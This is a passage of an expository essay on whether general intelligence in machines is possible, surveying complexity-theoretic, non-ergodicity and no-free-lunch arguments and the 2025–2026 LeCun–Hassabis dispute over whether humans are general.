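B is the set of all possible behaviours, B<sub>s</sub> is the subset that suits situation s, and ε is a small margin. If 20 of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, a random choice is right 20 per cent of the time, and a program that is right 21 per cent of the time could be good enough. According to the theorem, even this task is intractable.

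The proof relies on another problem, in which every example has a yes-or-no label. Either some short, fast program predicts all the labels, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. If the engineer had a fast general method for her own task, she could use it to tell them apart:

1. She trains a program on some of the labelled examples.
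2. She tests it on new ones.
3. If it is right noticeably more than half the time, the first case holds. If not, the second does.

So if NP-hard problems are intractable, she can't have such a method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof concerns a method that works for every distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. Human behaviour is only one such distribution, and it is highly structured. For instance, people playing chess mostly make legal moves. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on the artificial distributions that the proof relies on.

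He points out that the same proof would apply to recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although neural networks have learned to do this. It would even apply to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. These tasks are possible because their examples have structure, and programmers can choose a learning method that suits that structure.

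Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that it is a hard case. Examples of people doing complicated calculations, such as encrypting a message, might help show this, but people usually do these calculations on paper, and a machine that could see the intermediate steps might learn them more easily.

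His objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human-like machines. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language, reports that the theorem makes no additional assumptions about the class of models, but engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a learning method. The theorem also doesn't affect the ideal claim, because universal search was never fast.

### Minds that nobody can model

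The philosophers Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that the constructive claim is false because mathematics cannot describe the human mind well enough. They claim that nobody could ever obtain the brain's equations and starting conditions, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew them. Their objection differs from the incomputability of AIXI, whose formula is known but too demanding for any computer.

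Their main reason is that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, which means an average over many cases can differ from what happens in one case over time. They illustrate this with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is equally likely to grow by 50 per cent or shrink by 40 per cent. The average over many players grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the money she started with. If everyone starts with $100, the expected amount after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but a typical player has 52 cents.

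Machine learning relies on averages too. A program that makes few errors on past examples should make few on new ones if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life provides no fixed distribution, because people keep creating new situations. They also rule out simulating a brain directly, because this would require knowing the state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles and of everything around them that affects them.

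The computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, had already answered a book-length version of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. He objects that the argument shows only that nobody can model complex systems perfectly with current mathematics. Ruling out every future method would require a proof like Turing's for the halting problem, and Landgrebe and Smith don't give one. Some of the experts they cite even say that complex systems are algorithmic.

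Rapaport also denies that a machine would need a perfect model. A self-driving car has to be at least as safe as a human driver, and human drivers have accidents. People get by with incomplete models of the world, so a machine might too. Human fallibility therefore helps the constructive claim by lowering the standard a machine has to meet. The machine would not have to copy the brain either, if it could do what people do in some other way.

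Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains are entirely physical and can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. Evolution produced those brains by trial and error, without a mathematical model of them. Landgrebe and Smith's argument doesn't explain why a search on a computer could never do something similar. They are right that success on past data does not guarantee success when circumstances change, but human experience doesn't guarantee it either.

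Their argument does not affect the claim about the ideal, since an ideal can be impossible to build. It does make a complete model of a person look unattainable. Psychologists can work without such a model, as they did when they studied the four-in-a-row game.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no search method does better than any other on average across all possible problems, provided that every problem counts equally and no method examines the same candidate twice.

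An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box may or may not contain a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player finds her first prize in the first box she opens in four of the arrangements, in the second box in two, and in the third box in one. In the remaining arrangement, all the boxes are empty. These numbers are the same whatever order she opens the boxes in, so no method is better on average.

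A method can do better only if some arrangements are more likely than others. If the third box usually contains a prize, opening it first makes sense. Every successful search therefore depends on assumptions about the problems it is applied to, even if it never makes a mistake.

The ideal claim still holds because its theories give some problems more weight than others. Legg and Hutter's measure favors simple environments, so an agent that expects simplicity can score well on it. But the theorems mean that logic alone cannot justify this preference for simplicity, which is justified only if the real world is simple in the relevant way.

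Stuart Armstrong, in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, finds the theorems themselves uninteresting because nobody needs a machine that does well in every environment. He worries that something stronger may be true, and that a generalist may always do much worse than a specialist. In his example, three machines take equal effort to build:

| Social, spatial and scientific ability | Power (the three scores multiplied) |
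|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The most specialised machine is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises low ones. Armstrong made up these numbers to show only that this could happen, and he is still convinced that general intelligence is possible.

### Are people general?

Armstrong also thinks that people are very far from being general intelligences, because they would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated Turing machine chosen at random does. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could make such predictions, and that people can learn hundreds of specialities, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never prepared them.

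The dispute became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he said people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems beyond them. He also argued that people play chess badly because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play.

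The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, because of the no-free-lunch theorems. But he said that brains are approximately Turing machines, and that such a system could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He thought it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

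LeCun and three co-authors answered him in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that what people could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because with the time and memory people have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

A simple count supports them. A memory of b bits can hold any one of at most 2<sup>b</sup> different programs. There are 2<sup>2<sup>60</sup></sup> ways to answer a yes-or-no question for every string of 60 bits, and for almost all of them, no program would fit even in a memory of a million billion bits. However, nearly all of these sets of answers have no pattern, and hardly anyone would want to learn them. Every finite machine has the same limitation, so the count does not show that people are narrow compared with anything that could exist.

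Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks, because sharing the energy among infinitely many would leave almost none for each. This assumes that learning one task doesn't help with others. Yet they recommend that AI systems learn models of the world partly because such models can help with unfamiliar tasks, and they propose measuring progress by how quickly a system learns new skills.

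*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the more useful answer that generality comes in degrees, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel also hold. People can't learn everything, but they are far more general than the chess computer Deep Blue. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, fall in between, since they could also learn chess and some video games. But nobody has a mature theory of how to measure generality.

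On this view, LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about what to call human abilities than about what those abilities are. The descriptive claim depends only on the range of problems that people actually solve. The constructive claim requires a machine that can learn to solve at least as wide a range. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out such a machine. They rule out only a machine that outperforms every other when all possible problems count equally.
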